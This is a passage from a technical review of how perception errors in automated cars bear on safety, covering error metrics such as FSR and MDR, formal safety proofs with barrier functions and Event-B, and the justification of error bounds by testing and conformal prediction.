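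A camera suits this measure because it captures the vehicle and the lane markings in the same image, so software can tell whether the vehicle is between the markings without knowing how far away it is. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also plan to use a detailed map of the lanes. If the software misjudges where the lane runs, it will put even a correctly measured vehicle in the wrong place. *EPSM* (2025) therefore combines errors in detecting objects and lanes in one safety score that accounts for how each affects the other.

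### The cost of a wrong decision

The lane-based measure matters because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues can link it to the quality of the car's decisions. Their driving software gives each available action a score Q(s, a), which estimates how well the drive will go if the car takes action a in state s. With exact perception the car would choose the best action, a*. With the perceived state ŝ it chooses â, the action that looks best in ŝ. Perception is accurate enough if

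Q(s, â) ≥ Q(s, a*) − γ,

where both scores use the true state s and γ is the loss that the designer accepts. A sensing system is "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory, if this holds with probability at least 1 − φ. The designer can set several pairs of γ and φ, for instance to allow mild mistakes often and gross ones almost never.

Suppose driving on scores 9, slowing slightly scores 8.8 and braking hard scores 3. With γ = 0.5, an error that makes the car slow slightly is acceptable and one that makes it brake hard is a failure, regardless of how large either error is in metres.

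A lemma then turns this condition into an error bound. It assumes that if every object's lane-based error is at most e, no action's score changes by more than L × e, where the constant L measures how steeply the scores react. According to the lemma, perception is probably approximately correct if the error stays within γ/L with probability at least 1 − φ.

The limit should be half as large, γ/(2L), because an error can lower the score of the best action while raising that of another. Suppose driving on truly scores 9 and slowing down scores 8, and an error changes each score by 0.6. The car may then compute scores of 8.4 and 8.6, slow down and lose 1.0, although the lemma bounds the loss at 0.6.

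The limit can also become very strict. If the score for driving on falls from 9 to 2 when a stopped vehicle's position shifts by half a lane width, L is at least 14. With γ = 0.5, the corrected limit is 0.018, which allows errors of 6 cm sideways and 2.7 m along the lane at 150 m. The lemma uses one value of L for both directions, so high sensitivity to sideways errors also removes most of the tolerance along the lane. Using a separate value for each direction would avoid this.

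Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe their condition as sufficient but not necessary for a comfortable ride. If the system misses a slower vehicle 100 m ahead and detects it 0.1 s later, the first decision was wrong, but the passengers notice nothing. The probability 1 − φ is taken over situations recorded from human drivers, so engineers can test new software on stored data. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect the car's own driving style to change the mix of situations very little.

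### Distance from the boundary

The lemma concerns comfort. For safety, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define two errors. In a safety-critical miss, the sensing system judges a dangerous situation safe, and in a safety-critical ghost, it judges a safe situation dangerous. Measurement errors could cause either, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider this unlikely because a comfortable driving style usually keeps the car far from the minimum safe distance. They add no error term to that distance, and rely on three independent sensing systems to make the remaining mistakes rare.

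How far the car stays from the boundary depends on the parameters. One of the paper's sample driving goals is to follow another car at a distance of 2 s, or 60 m at 30 m/s. With the response time and braking rates from the earlier braking example, the minimum gap is 33.75 m, which leaves a 26.25 m margin for error. With the sample RSS values from the first section, the minimum is 69.9 m, so the car is 9.9 m too close.

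A large gap also protects the car only while it stays large. If traffic slowly closes up at about 30 m/s, the car must recognise when the gap reaches 33.75 m. With a 10 per cent overestimate, it responds at 30.7 m. When the car approaches a stopped vehicle, the same overestimate changes the decision only while the true gap is between 90 and 81.8 m, which the car covers in 0.27 s. Counting the readings on which the error mattered would make it look rare, but a persistent overestimate would delay braking on every approach.

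Weast (2020), writing for Intel in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, describes RSS as adding distance in case the sensors are slightly off. But his list of the safe-distance formula's inputs does not include sensing error, and he does not say how much distance RSS adds.

### Comparing the sets of safe actions

Weast also argues that a sensing failure should count only if it affects the car's ability to follow its safety rules, so failing to see an object 50 m off the side of the road would not count. *PURSS* (2020), by Salay, Czarnecki and four co-authors, makes this idea precise for RSS, which gives a set of safe actions, Safe(s), for any state s. In *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, slides on this work, Czarnecki calls an error irrelevant to safety if Safe(s) is the same for the true and the perceived state.

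An error that changes the set of allowed actions may still be safe. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) explains that a risk arises only if the perceived state allows an action that the true state does not. The table applies both tests to the car that needs 90 m to stop.

| True gap | Perceived gap | Actions allowed in the true state | Actions allowed in the perceived state | Result |
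|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 165 m | Drive on or brake | Drive on or brake | No effect on safety |
| 92 m | 88 m | Drive on or brake | Brake | Needless braking |
| 88 m | 92 m | Brake | Drive on or brake | Possible collision |

The test works for every kind of error, including misses and wrong classifications, without a separate threshold for each. It also has the limits of RSS. For example, under the test the second row counts as no risk, although needless hard braking can endanger the car behind.

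An earlier method by Salay and colleagues, which the review also describes, measures how much harm an error could do. It compares the worst outcome of the action the car chooses with the worst outcome of the action it would choose with correct perception. If the system mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist and drives less cautiously around cyclists, the worst outcome is more severe than it would be with correct perception. The method requires knowing how the car's planner reacts to every object, whereas the RSS test assumes only that the planner obeys RSS.

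Czarnecki's slides give examples of the accuracy such an analysis might require. To tell whether an object blocks the lane, the car must know the object's distance to within 5 cm at all times, with an error probability of 10⁻⁹. To follow a vehicle, it must know the distance to within 25 cm and the speed to within 0.5 m/s 90 per cent of the time, with an error probability of 10⁻⁴. These bounds are absolute, and both distance bounds are far below the 0.83 m standard deviation of the lidar tracker on the French motorway. Czarnecki concludes that machine learning cannot yet reach the certainty that collision avoidance requires and is more useful for reducing risk well in advance.

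### Overstated and understated danger

*MTBF Model for AVs* calls errors that overstate danger, such as ghosts, Type I, and errors that understate it, such as misses, Type II. Either is relevant to safety only if it changes the planner's decision, by causing an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre or preventing a necessary one. For a car following another, a Type II error is relevant when

d̂ > d_min > d.

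An object that the system misses counts as infinitely far away, so the same test covers misses and wrong distances.

The paper applies this to motorway driving at 80 to 180 km/h, using 150 hours of drone recordings from German motorways. It concludes that Type I errors matter less there. A false alarm that makes a car at 130 km/h brake at 8 m/s² for one second would lead to a collision with severe or fatal injuries only if the car behind is less than 20 m away, a gap of about 0.55 s.

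A missed vehicle, a Type II error, could matter in about 20 per cent of the recorded driving time, when the car ahead was braking or was slower and close. German drivers cause one accident with severe or fatal injuries in about 130,000 hours on motorways. To match them, an automated car could have at most one severe miss in about 26,000 hours. In 1.4 hours of recordings from another dataset, a lidar detector missed a safety-relevant object three times, in 17 images altogether.

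This comparison is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a prediction of accidents. The detector was an academic one working alone, and because the recordings lacked speeds, the study treated every missed vehicle as stationary. It also counted each of the 17 images as a separate error. It did not measure distance and speed errors, which it assumed were negligible compared with misses, so it does not show how often a distance error makes a dangerous gap look safe.

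### Fixed thresholds and sequences of errors

Some engineers use fixed thresholds instead. In *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021) set benchmarks for the lidar-based monitor described earlier. They chose a position error of about 1 m, which they describe as half a lane width, and a speed error of about 3 m/s. A 1 m error can make a vehicle appear to be in the wrong lane or a pedestrian on the wrong side of the kerb. They state that no universal threshold exists, because the effect of an error depends on the situation.

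A lateral error of 1 m is a sensible benchmark, even though half of a 3.5 m lane is 1.75 m. A 1.8 m wide car in the middle of that lane has only 0.85 m on each side, so a 1 m shift would put it over the line. In simulation, the monitor reliably detected position errors above 0.7 m. It reliably detected brief speed errors above 2 m/s, but persistent ones only above 6 m/s, twice the 3 m/s benchmark. A persistent error of 3 m/s in the lead car's speed adds 10.7 m to the required gap at 30 m/s, and the monitor would usually fail to detect it.

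A threshold for a single reading also ignores how long an error lasts. *The missing link* therefore defines a hazard as a driving scenario paired with a pattern of errors that causes a crash in it. For example, the perception system might miss objects within 20 m in at least 30 per cent of the images. For a car waiting to turn left, the hazardous patterns are those in which it misses an oncoming vehicle, or misjudges the vehicle's position or speed, for long enough to start the turn. Engineers have to find the hazardous patterns for each scenario by analysis and experiment. They then know which error rates to measure, and they can reuse the scenario analysis when they replace the perception system.

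### Scoring an error by the effort it demands

Kaul and colleagues score each error by the braking or steering it would demand, without needing a planner. For a ghost, they calculate the braking that would avoid the imaginary object. If the ghost is R metres ahead, the closing speed is Δv and the reaction time is t, the car must brake at

a = Δv² / (2(R − Δv·t)).

They average this over the images in which the ghost requires braking, then multiply by the time the ghost lasts to get the False Speed Reduction (FSR), in metres per second. For a missed object, they use a similar equation that includes the object's own acceleration. The highest value reached while the system misses the object is the Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR). A third score, Lateral Evasion Acceleration (LEA), is the sideways acceleration needed to steer the car clear.

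In one scene, a ghost stayed 20 to 25 m ahead of a car travelling at about 8 m/s for 19 s. It never required more than 1.6 m/s² of braking, but its FSR was 7.2 m/s. Two ghosts in another scene required about 6 m/s² for only 1.5 s and had FSRs of 9.5 and 8.7 m/s, while one that required 1.46 m/s² for 12 s had an FSR of 17.5 m/s.

The team tested three detection systems on two public driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. AB3DMOT and CenterPoint use lidar, and BEVFusion adds cameras. A detection counted as correct if its centre was within 2 m of a real object's centre. A miss was critical if avoiding a collision required a deceleration of at least 4 m/s², and a ghost was critical if its FSR was at least 2.5 m/s. The table gives the results for cars on nuScenes, counting each missed car or ghost once, however long the error lasted.

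| System | Missed cars | Critical misses | Ghost cars | Critical ghosts | Sum of FSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 3,252 | 696 | 36,239 | 4,816 | 60,242 m/s |
| CenterPoint | 3,554 | 764 | 40,172 | 3,468 | 39,955 m/s |
| BEVFusion | 3,865 | 919 | 3,440 | 454 | 4,723 m/s |

CenterPoint produced more ghosts than AB3DMOT, but its total FSR was a third lower because its ghosts required less braking or disappeared sooner. On Argoverse 2, however, CenterPoint's total FSR was more than twice AB3DMOT's, so their ranking depends on the dataset. BEVFusion had by far the fewest ghosts but the highest number of critical misses. Across all the tests, 65 to 93 per cent of errors fell below the critical thresholds.

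The share of critical errors depends heavily on which objects the method considers. Before scoring an object, it checks whether the object and the automated car could collide within 5 s if each accelerated within set limits. The sideways limit is 2 m/s², so each vehicle could move 25 m sideways in that time. The check ignores lanes, and 98 per cent of the missed objects passed it and were scored. About 90 per cent of the critical missed cars on nuScenes were outside the automated car's path, typically more than 20 m to the side.

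Kaul and colleagues also tried a stricter check that follows a single predicted path for each vehicle. For cars and trucks combined on nuScenes, critical misses fell from 2,946 to 47 and critical ghosts from 12,562 to 99. The stricter check can overlook collisions that a later manoeuvre would cause, so 47 may be too low. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to find cases worth examining, but warn against using them to certify safety.

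Individual scores can also be unrealistic. The highest FSR for a ghost car was 200 m/s, more speed than any car could lose. It reached this value, equal to 20 s of braking at the cap of 10 m/s², because the recorded car does not slow down in response to the ghost. FSR is therefore better read as a measure of nuisance than as a loss of speed.

MDR can overstate the danger when the missed car is braking. Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s, 30 m apart, and the missed car brakes at 4 m/s². The published equations give an MDR of 4.0 m/s², which counts as a critical miss, because they treat the missed car as still decelerating after it has stopped. The missed car actually stops after 28 m, and the following car needs to brake at only 2.1 m/s².

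The 2 m matching rule also distorts the scores. Kaul and colleagues point out that an object the system places 2.1 m from its true position may receive a high MDR. An object it places 1.9 m to the side receives no score, although that error can place a vehicle outside its lane.

MDR flags cases that time-to-collision (TTC) does not. Among 3,237 misses with an MDR above 3 m/s², 42 per cent never had a TTC below 2 s. Some of these will be objects far to the side. FSR adds less, because it ranks ghosts almost the same way as the braking rate in the formula (rank correlation 0.89). It mainly adds duration.

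### The same error with different planners

All these scores rely on an assumption about how the car reacts. Other methods run a planner once on the true objects and once on the perceived ones, then compare the results. Hoss and colleagues describe one method, PKL, which uses a planner trained to imitate human drivers. It measures how much perception errors change the probability that the planner assigns to the path the human driver took.

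The effect of better perception on safety depends on the planner. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) tested two published planners, IDM and PDM-Closed, on nuPlan, a benchmark for driving decisions, and compared a low-compute perception mode with a high-compute one. With IDM, the choice of mode changed the safety score in only 5 of 1,440 situations. With PDM-Closed, it changed the score more often, and in 44 per cent of the affected situations the high-compute mode made the score worse. Using the high-compute mode everywhere reduced the total safety loss by 9.8 per cent. Using it only in the 20 per cent of situations where it helped most reduced the loss by 14.7 per cent, although a real car would have to identify those situations in advance.

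## Can safety be proved when the car knows its surroundings only approximately?

A proof can establish that a car never collides as long as every perception error stays within its bound. Unlike tests, which cover only the situations engineers try, a proof covers every combination of gap, speed and error that a mathematical model of the car allows. It applies to a real car only if the model's assumptions hold, including the error bound.

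### A condition that stays true

To prove safety, engineers look for an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and remains true whatever the controller and other road users do within the model. "The car has not hit anything" does not work as an invariant, because a car 1 m behind a stopped vehicle at 30 m/s satisfies it and will collide anyway. For a car that can brake at b, a better condition is that the gap is at least the braking distance:

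d ≥ v²/(2b).

While the car brakes at b, the gap and the braking distance both shrink by v metres per second, so the condition remains true until the car stops. Before the car drives on without braking, the controller must check that the condition will still be true at its next decision.

*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, 2024) applies this condition to a car that has to stop at a set point on the shoulder of a road. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network too complex to verify, drives while there is distance to spare. If two more control cycles at full acceleration could violate the condition, the software hands over to a simple controller that brakes. The model assumes the car's position and speed are known exactly.

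With perception error, the invariant is still about the true gap d, but the controller can test only the perceived gap d̂. The proof must therefore show that if d̂ passes the test, the condition on d holds.

### Repairing a controller that ignores error

Kobayashi and colleagues (2021), whose pool heater example appears in the first section, automate much of this step. Their software takes a controller designed for exact readings and an error bound, and tries to produce a controller that is safe for every true state that fits a reading. The models are written in Event-B, a language that describes a system as a list of events, each with a condition for when it can happen and an effect.

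The heater's three rules are to heat water below 30 °C, hold it between 30 and 40 °C, and cool it above 40 °C. Each rule allows any change that ends in the permitted range of 30 to 40 °C. In the earlier example, with a reading of 29 °C and an error of up to 3 °C, the controller cannot determine whether the heating rule or the holding rule applies. The safe increases, 4 to 8 degrees, are the ones both rules allow.

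Kobayashi and colleagues offer two repair methods. Action-preserving robustification keeps only the actions that every possibly applicable rule allows. The repaired controller then takes only actions that the original could have taken with an exact reading, so it is safe if the original is. If the rules have no action in common, the software tries action-repurposing robustification, which uses an action from one rule wherever that action is safe, even if another rule should apply.

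In their case study, the designer saves energy by letting the holding rule change the temperature by at most 4 degrees. If the reading is 27 °C and the error can be up to 3 °C, the water is between 24 and 30 °C. Water at 24 °C needs at least 6 more degrees, but the holding rule allows water at 30 °C no more than 4, so no action satisfies both rules. Adding 6 to 10 degrees is still safe across the whole range, so action-repurposing robustification uses the heating rule, and sometimes heats water that was already warm enough.

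In this case study, action-preserving robustification tolerates errors of up to 2 °C. Action-repurposing robustification tolerates up to 5 °C, half the width of the permitted range, but loses the energy saving. A designer can use these limits to choose between a cheap thermometer and an accurate one.

The same reasoning applies to the car in the earlier braking example, which needs 90 m to stop from 30 m/s. Suppose its original controller holds a constant speed when the gap is at least 90 m and brakes otherwise. With an error bound of 1 m, a reading of 90.5 m could mean a true gap of 89.5 m, where the car must brake, or 91.5 m, where the original controller drives on. Action-preserving robustification fails because no single action matches the original controller at both gaps. Braking is safe at both, so the repurposed controller brakes at any reading below 91 m, the threshold derived earlier.

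If the original rule had only permitted the car to drive on, as RSS does, braking would have been allowed at every gap and action-preserving robustification would have worked. A controller that allows more actions when perception is exact is therefore easier to adapt to sensor error.

### Proofs about motion

Event-B models move in discrete steps, but a car moves continuously between decisions. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, by Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, uses differential dynamic logic, in which a program can contain both decisions, such as whether to brake, and differential equations for the motion that follows. The formula F → [α]G means that if F is true at the start, G is true after every possible run of the program α.

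The program models uncertainty by letting the perceived position take any value within δ of the true one before each decision. The proof must hold for every such value.

Without a position error, the robot may keep driving if

d > v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (a/b + 1)(aρ²/2 + ρ(v + V)).

Here v is the robot's speed, b its braking rate, a its highest acceleration, ρ the longest time between decisions and V the highest speed of any obstacle. The first term is the robot's braking distance, and the second is how far an obstacle can approach while the robot brakes. The last term covers the time until the next decision, during which the robot may accelerate and so need longer to stop. If obstacles are stationary, V is zero and the expression equals the RSS minimum gap behind a stationary vehicle.

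When its position error is at most δ, the robot tests the estimated distance d̂ instead of the true distance d and adds δ to the right-hand side of the inequality.

Suppose the robot and the obstacles move at up to 1 m/s, a and b are both 1 m/s² and ρ is 0.05 s. The required distance is 1.70 m with exact readings and 1.80 m with an error of up to 10 cm. The paper's list of examples gives 0.61 m for the exact case, but that is the value for a stationary obstacle.

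The proof is possible because the robot may brake whatever the sensor reads, so the error affects only the decision to keep driving. If the perceived distance exceeds the requirement by δ, the true distance exceeds the original requirement, and braking will still be safe at the next decision. The proof does not cover a controller that calculates its braking rate from the perceived distance. In the earlier example, such a controller hit the stopped car at 3.1 m/s because its sensor always read 1 m too long.

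Mitsch and colleagues also had to define what "collision-free" means when obstacles can move freely. Their proofs with sensor error establish passive safety, which means that the robot never collides while it is moving, though another vehicle may still hit it once it has stopped. Passive safety alone is too weak for road traffic, because it counts a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway as safe. A stricter version for exact readings, passive friendly safety, adds enough distance for an obstacle to react and brake after the robot has stopped.

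### Barrier functions with a term for measurement error

A control barrier function suits a controller that continuously adjusts its braking. It gives each state x a number h(x) that is zero or positive when the state is safe. For a car approaching a stationary vehicle, h can be the distance left over after braking, d − v²/(2b). The controller prevents h from falling below zero by limiting how fast it may fall:

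ḣ ≥ −αh,

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and α is a positive constant. When h is large it may fall quickly, and when it reaches zero it may not fall at all. The four-legged robot in the earlier section on braking used a rule of this kind.

If the car brakes at rate u, then ḣ = −v + vu/b, and the condition becomes

u ≥ b(1 − αh/v).

With b = 6 m/s² and α = 0.5 per second, a car at 30 m/s that is 100 m from the obstacle has h = 25 m and must brake at at least 3.5 m/s². If the driving software requests less, the controller raises the request to 3.5 m/s². Otherwise it leaves the request unchanged.

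Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extended the method to uncertain measurements. Their controller evaluates the condition at the perceived state x̂ and subtracts a penalty. If δ is the largest possible error in the state, the condition is

ḣ(x̂, u) − δ(L₁ + L₂ + L₃|u|) ≥ −αh(x̂).

The three constants measure how much the condition could change per unit of error. L₁ covers the change in h without any control action, L₂ covers the permitted rate αh, and L₃ covers the effect of the control action. The L₃ term grows with the strength of the action because the action's effect is uncertain, so a stronger action is not always safer.

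If the car knows its speed exactly but its distance estimate can be wrong, L₁ and L₃ are zero and L₂ equals α. The penalty is then αδ, which has the same effect as assuming the obstacle is δ nearer. With δ = 10 m, the car that perceives a gap of 100 m must brake at 4.5 m/s² instead of 3.5 m/s².

Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that must keep its tilt within limits. In one test they subtracted a constant 0.2 from the true tilt angle. The vehicle left the safe set with an ordinary barrier function and stayed inside it with the measurement-robust one.

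In a more realistic test, a model trained on 800 labelled images estimated the tilt and position from simulated camera images. With the bound again set to 0.2, the measurement-robust controller kept the vehicle safe and the ordinary controller did not. The largest error was 0.201 with the measurement-robust controller and 0.183 with the ordinary one, so the error in the successful run slightly exceeded the bound and the guarantee did not strictly apply.

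The experiments compare single runs from the same starting state, so they illustrate the method but don't show how often it succeeds. The team also estimated the constants from slopes between neighboring points on a grid. A steeper slope somewhere between those points would make the true constants larger than the estimates and the calculated penalty too small.

### Error sets for learned perception

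Dean and colleagues used one error bound throughout their tests, but a camera's error depends on what it can see. In *Epistemically Aware Predictive Visuomotor Control*, Leeman, Zhan and colleagues let the bound vary with the state. Their software reduces each image to a few numbers that should depend on the state in a simple way, then uses a fitted formula to predict how far off those numbers may be in each state.

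In one simulation, an overhead camera viewed a car park with part of the ground hidden behind a black rectangle. The predicted error limit was largest in the hidden area. The controller plans a path, surrounds it with a tube of all the states the car could reach under any allowed sequence of errors, and keeps the whole tube clear of obstacles. Larger error limits widen the tube, so the planned path curved away from the hidden area. A controller that planned from single estimates stayed in that area longer, and the same type of controller hit obstacles in a separate test with a simulated quadcopter.

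The safety certificate holds only while the errors stay within the predicted limits. In tests, they exceeded those limits on six of 500 images, or 1.2 per cent. If each of the 30 steps in the car's plan had an independent 1.2 per cent chance of exceeding the limits, about 30 per cent of runs would include at least one violation. A violation need not cause a collision, but the proof no longer rules one out.

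*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach with a controller that uses the history of readings instead of only the latest one, and a model that includes a one-step delay between taking an image and using it. For each safety limit, the method adds up the largest effect each past error and disturbance could have, then checks that the planned path leaves enough room for the total. The team tested it on a simulated car, quadcopter and humanoid robot, and on a small real robot that steered around obstacles using its own camera. The guarantee covers only the length of the plan, so a car that keeps driving needs a new safe plan.

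An error bound fitted to familiar images may not hold for unfamiliar ones. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) describes measurement-robust barrier functions as suitable for static, bounded errors, and proposes an adaptive method for images unlike those in the training data. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* accounts for disturbances to the motion as well as uncertainty about the state.

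### When the bound is too large

When the error exceeds 5 °C, the heater may have no safe action. A car has the same problem when stopping and continuing can both be dangerous.

Suppose a car approaches a crossing at 15 m/s. With a response time of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², it needs 26.25 m to stop. A vehicle then emerges from a hidden side road and will reach the crossing in 2.5 s. To clear the crossing first, the car must travel the distance to it plus 10 m for the crossing's width and the car's length. At 15 m/s the car covers 37.5 m in 2.5 s, so it can pass safely if it is no more than 27.5 m from the crossing.

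If the distance is measured exactly, the car always has a safe option, because it can stop from 26.25 m or more and pass from 27.5 m or less. If the measurement can be off by up to 1 m, stopping is certain to be safe only at a reading of at least 27.25 m, and passing only at a reading of at most 26.5 m. At a reading of 27 m, neither option is certain to be safe.

The range of distances from which the car can stop overlaps the range from which it can pass by 1.25 m, so the largest error that always leaves a safe action is half of that, about 0.63 m. Driving more slowly can increase this limit. At 12 m/s the car can stop from 18 m or more and pass from 20 m or less, so the overlap is 2 m and the largest tolerable error is 1 m.

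Approaching a stopped vehicle is easier because the car can always start braking earlier. Even then, a controller can require more braking than the car can deliver. In the barrier function example, suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s and the true gap is 75 m, exactly the distance needed to stop at 6 m/s². If the sensor reads 10 m too short, the controller receives a gap of 65 m. It subtracts another 10 m in case the sensor reads too long, so it plans for 55 m, which requires braking at about 8 m/s². If the brakes can deliver only 6 m/s², no action satisfies the barrier condition, although braking at 6 m/s² would avoid the collision.

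Dean and colleagues also count the error twice when they calculate how accurate a sensor must be, but they don't limit how strong the control action can be. Their formula would therefore accept any distance error for a moving car whose speed is known exactly, on the assumption that the car can brake as hard as the condition requires. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) looks for conditions that keep the true state safe when control actions are limited and the controller has only an estimate of the state with bounded error.

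The car's software still has to do something when no action satisfies the condition. Dean and colleagues add a slack variable, which lets the controller violate the condition in exchange for a large penalty in its calculation. The controller can then always compute an action, usually the one that comes closest to satisfying the condition, but safety is no longer guaranteed.

A large error bound can also keep a machine safe by preventing it from moving. Mitsch and colleagues calculate how fast a robot may pass through a doorway with stationary obstacles 0.25 m away. With a and b at 1 m/s² and ρ at 0.05 s, the limit is 0.61 m/s. Adding a position error of 10 cm to their condition lowers the limit to 0.45 m/s, and an error of 20 cm lowers it to 0.22 m/s. At 25 cm the robot is not allowed to start. They therefore prove that a robot can reach a goal or cross an intersection under stated conditions,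 but those proofs assume exact readings.

### What the proofs assume

The 2021 Event-B method assumes that errors do not accumulate. After every action, the controller gets a new reading with an error within the bound. This assumption is reasonable for a sensor that keeps measuring the distance to a visible vehicle, but it fails when a lorry hides the vehicle and the tracker has to predict its position. If the last speed estimate was wrong by 1 m/s, the predicted position drifts by 3 m in 3 s, even if the vehicle keeps its speed. A proof can cover this case only if the bound grows with the time since the last detection.

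Mitsch and colleagues also prove safety when the brakes deliver only a fraction of the requested deceleration, provided that the controller knows the smallest possible fraction and uses the reduced deceleration to calculate its safe distance. In the running example, brakes at 80 per cent of 6 m/s² increase the braking distance from 75 to 93.75 m. The extra 18.75 m is about twice the 9 m margin for a 10 per cent distance error, so overestimating the road's grip can matter more than sensor error. Their proof that allows for speed error also assumes that the robot knows exactly when it has stopped.

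Missed objects are harder to include in a proof. In the model of Mitsch and colleagues, the obstacle can be anywhere and the distance test must pass, which amounts to testing every obstacle. If the detector misses one, the real robot skips a test that the proof relies on. Dean and colleagues assume that each image determines the state uniquely, which is false when one vehicle hides another.

A designer could add missed objects to the error set by treating an apparently empty road as one that may contain a stopped car. But if that car could be 1 m ahead, no speed would be safe, so the designer would have to assume that the system never misses anything within a certain range. With a range of 50 m, a car that responds in 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s² could drive at up to 21.7 m/s (78 km/h). But BMW's safety case, described earlier, concludes that no current perception system can be guaranteed to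 detect every pedestrian within 50 m.

Mitsch and colleagues partly address the areas a robot cannot see by requiring it to be able to stop within the area it can see. Obstacles outside that area are responsible for not running into the robot. This rule covers a limited field of view, but not an object within view that the detector misses.

Most of these proofs also start from a controller that would be safe with perfect perception. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) explicitly assumes that some ideal pair of perception system and controller keeps the car within a safe set. If the controller is unsafe even with exact readings, for example because its design assumes too much about how other drivers behave, adding an error margin does not make it safe.

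Some assumptions can be checked while the car is driving. Mitsch and colleagues describe a monitor that compares successive readings and stops the robot if the change between them is impossible under the model. The monitor can detect an obstacle that moves faster than V. It may not detect a sensor that always reads 2 m too long, because a constant offset does not affect the changes between readings.

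A proof can also cover the switch to a more cautious controller. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) considers a car that has to pull over across several lanes. The main controller guarantees that the car reaches its stopping place, but only if the other vehicles keep a constant speed. If one of them changes speed, the car falls back on the RSS following rule, which avoids a collision but may not get the car to the shoulder. The proof covers both controllers and the switch between them. A similar design could switch from a 1 m error bound to a 10 m bound when perception gets worse. But a car can measure a change in another vehicle's speed, while it needs a second source of information to detect that its own distance error has grown.

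## How is a bound justified, and what happens when it is exceeded?

The proofs described above take the error bound as given. Engineers have to get its value from a specification, from tests or from the perception software's estimate of its uncertainty. Each method leaves some chance that a real error will be larger than the bound.

### Specifications and tests

A specification starts from the decision the car has to make. Czarnecki's 25 cm limit describes how accurate perception must be for the car to follow another vehicle safely. A supplier can use the limit as a target, but it is not evidence that any sensor meets it.

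Tests provide evidence for a bound. Suppose engineers compare 1,000 readings with a reference instrument, find that the largest error is 0.9 m and adopt that as the bound. If the next reading comes from the same conditions, its error has a 1 in 1,001 chance of exceeding 0.9 m, because each of the 1,001 readings is equally likely to have the largest error. At ten readings a second with independent errors, that happens about once every 100 s. Rounding the bound up to 1 m makes this rarer, but the test does not show by how much.

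A test in which no error exceeds the bound is also weak evidence that the bound holds. If errors exceed 1 m once in 1,000 readings on average, a test of 1,000 independent readings has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such error. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a general version: if a fault has probability p, a test of 1/p cases fails to reveal it at least 13.5 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 independent readings with no error above 1 m. Consecutive readings of one parked van share much of their error, so 3,000 of them may provide little more evidence than a single reading.

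### Quantiles and reported uncertainty

A quantile is a value that a chosen share of errors does not exceed. If errors follow a normal distribution around zero, about 95 per cent lie within two standard deviations. The lidar tracker on the French motorway had a standard deviation of 0.83 m, so its 95 per cent limit would be about 1.7 m.

Extending the same curve to one error in a billion gives a limit of about 5 m, or six standard deviations. No practical test can check that limit, and rare errors often have different causes from common ones. If the fusion software assigns a bridge's radar echo to a van, the van's estimated distance may be wrong by 40 m, however small the ordinary noise is.

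Many trackers and neural networks output an uncertainty estimate for each object, which can grow in fog or at long range. Buerkle and colleagues' monitor uses this estimate to calculate the region an object may occupy. It then enlarges the region by a fixed safety margin, partly to allow for uncertainty missing from the tracker's output.

Reported uncertainty can be much too small. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) cites a test by Timans and colleagues on everyday photographs, in which intervals were meant to contain an object's true edges 90 per cent of the time. Intervals from an ensemble, a group of networks whose disagreement is used as the measure of uncertainty, did so only 21 per cent of the time. Intervals from conformal prediction did so 88 per cent of the time, but the method gave intervals only for objects that the detector had found.

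### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a bound without assuming a normal distribution or any other shape. Engineers collect n calibration cases for which they know the true state, calculate the error in each and sort the errors by size. To allow an excess with probability α, they take the error at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 calibration cases and α = 5 per cent, k is 190, so the bound is the 190th smallest error.

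The next error stays within this bound with probability at least 1 − α if the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every order of the 200 cases, including the new one, is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 200 positions, so it has a 95 per cent chance of being among the lowest 190.

The number of calibration cases limits how small α, the allowed rate of excess, can be. For α = 0.1 per cent, the bound would be the 200th smallest error, but there are only 199 errors, so no finite bound exists. Engineers need at least 999 cases for that rate, and almost a billion for a rate of one in a billion. When the calibration set is too small, the method in *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026), a robotics paper, treats the object as if it could be anywhere.

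The same method gives a missing prediction an infinite error, which is one way to include missed objects in a bound. With 199 cases and α = 5 per cent, the bound is the 190th smallest error, so ten misses make it infinite. The system then has no usable bound until the designer improves the detector or accepts a larger α.

A 95 per cent guarantee for each reading gives little protection over a whole approach. If a car takes 50 readings with independent errors, the chance that all of them stay within the bound is about 8 per cent. *Predictive Semantic Safety* therefore uses whole trajectories as calibration cases and sets a bound that covers all the chosen times together. The guarantee does not cover the moments between those times.

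The guarantee is also an average over all conditions. Suppose 90 per cent of driving takes place by day, when errors exceed the bound 2 per cent of the time, and the rest at night, when they exceed it 32 per cent of the time. The overall rate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 32 = 5 per cent, so the 95 per cent guarantee holds even though the bound covers only 68 per cent of errors at night.

### Coverage in fog and at night

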